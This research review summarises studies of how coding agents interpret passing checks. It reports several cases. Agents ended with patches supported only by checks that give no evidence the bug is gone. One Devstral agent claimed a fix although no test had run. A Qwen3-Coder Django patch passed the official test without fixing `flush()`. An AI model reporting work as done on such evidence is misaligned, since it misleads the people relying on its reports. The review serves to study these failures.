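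Xu and Wu reran agents' checks on the original faulty code to measure how often a passing check provides no evidence that the bug is gone. GPT-5.6 Sol made 643 attempts at 110 repair tasks. Of the 2,548 passing checks that the researchers could compare, 46% provided no such evidence. Among the runs without added feedback, 23.8% ended with a patch supported only by checks of this kind.

Some agents also received the result of rerunning their check on the faulty code. This reduced the share of such endings by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to consider the evidence (*p* = 0.0029), but the agents didn't repair measurably more bugs. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the rerun result had no detectable benefit over the reminder alone.

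*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between correctly reporting what a check ran and reaching the verdict those facts support. In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 interpreted 25 checks from 13 software repair tasks. Each model interpreted each check twice under each of four conditions, which combined different scopes with different rules for reaching a verdict, for a total of 400 interpretations. With a broad scope and a plain rule, Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 of 50 answers but the verdict right in only 32. In eight answers, it reported the facts correctly but wrongly declined to give a verdict.

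The second experiment found the reverse problem. Two models each interpreted 16 held-out checks under four conditions: the record of the run was either complete or missing, and the description of the bug was either shown or withheld. Of the 128 answers, 122 gave a verdict, and every verdict was correct. But 16 of those 122 answers misreported the facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the evidence allowed. The other 95 were right in every respect. Grading only the verdicts would have missed that more than a fifth of these answers contained an error that could mislead a reader.

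One of Gao's repair cases shows how a passing test can mislead even a careful reader. Programs often send output in batches, and calling `flush()` sends any waiting output immediately. In Django, a wrapper around the output ignored that call. Qwen3-Coder's patch left the wrapper's `flush()` as it was and made every `write()` flush instead. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether a flush has happened. It passed because the writes had caused one. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called `flush()`, no flush happened. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

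In another case, an agent using the model Devstral broke the function that starts Django's tests. Both requested checks returned "unknown" because no test had run, but the agent still claimed it had fixed the bug.

Gao chose cases that illustrate such problems, so the cases don't show how common the problems are. The repair agents used fairly small models, with 24 and 30 billion parameters, and the research archive is still private. OpenAI's Codex helped draft the paper and prepare the analysis code.

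### Is a green report an assurance?

None of these experiments gave a model a coverage, mutation or call-graph report, so we can only infer how models would treat one. A report of 100% branch coverage resembles an assurance, because it suggests the work is done and gives the model no line to inspect, whereas a surviving mutant points to a specific line, as an alarm would.

If the resemblance holds, models will be least careful where these tools are weakest. A model would probably check a surviving mutant, but it may stop looking because of a perfect score like the shop's, even though the fee for an order of exactly 50 is wrong. A report that nothing calls `legacy_fee` is even closer to Liu and Gao's false assurances, because it is a specific, false statement about the code.

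The case is weaker for coverage and mutation scores. Liu and Gao's assurances were false, whereas a 100% coverage figure can be accurate. The mistake would be to infer more from it than it shows, as in 11 of the answers in Gao's second experiment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar mistake outside software, in which models used a verification tool that checked only whether times matched, accepted its approval, and reported full confidence in a physically impossible situation. But models may have learned from their training text that high coverage doesn't mean correct code, and they may discount a percentage more readily than a statement about line 12.

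True results from these tools may also be more useful than the analyser's notes in Liu and Gao's study. Those notes described code that the model could already see, whereas a model can't reliably predict the results in a coverage or mutation report for a large project.

It is also unclear how far the asymmetry extends. Liu and Gao tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, most of them without extended reasoning. The models audited single functions of at most 300 lines and couldn't run anything. A coding agent that doubts a note about line 12 can write a test for it. However, the agents in Yang, Song and colleagues' study could use their tool again and still often repeated its wrong numbers.

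This would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could take functions with known bugs and tests that run every branch but miss those bugs, then ask models to review each function with and without its accurate 100% coverage report. If the models found fewer bugs with the report, they would be treating it as assurance that the code was correct. A third group could receive a list of surviving mutants, to test whether models find more bugs when the tool reports what the same tests missed.
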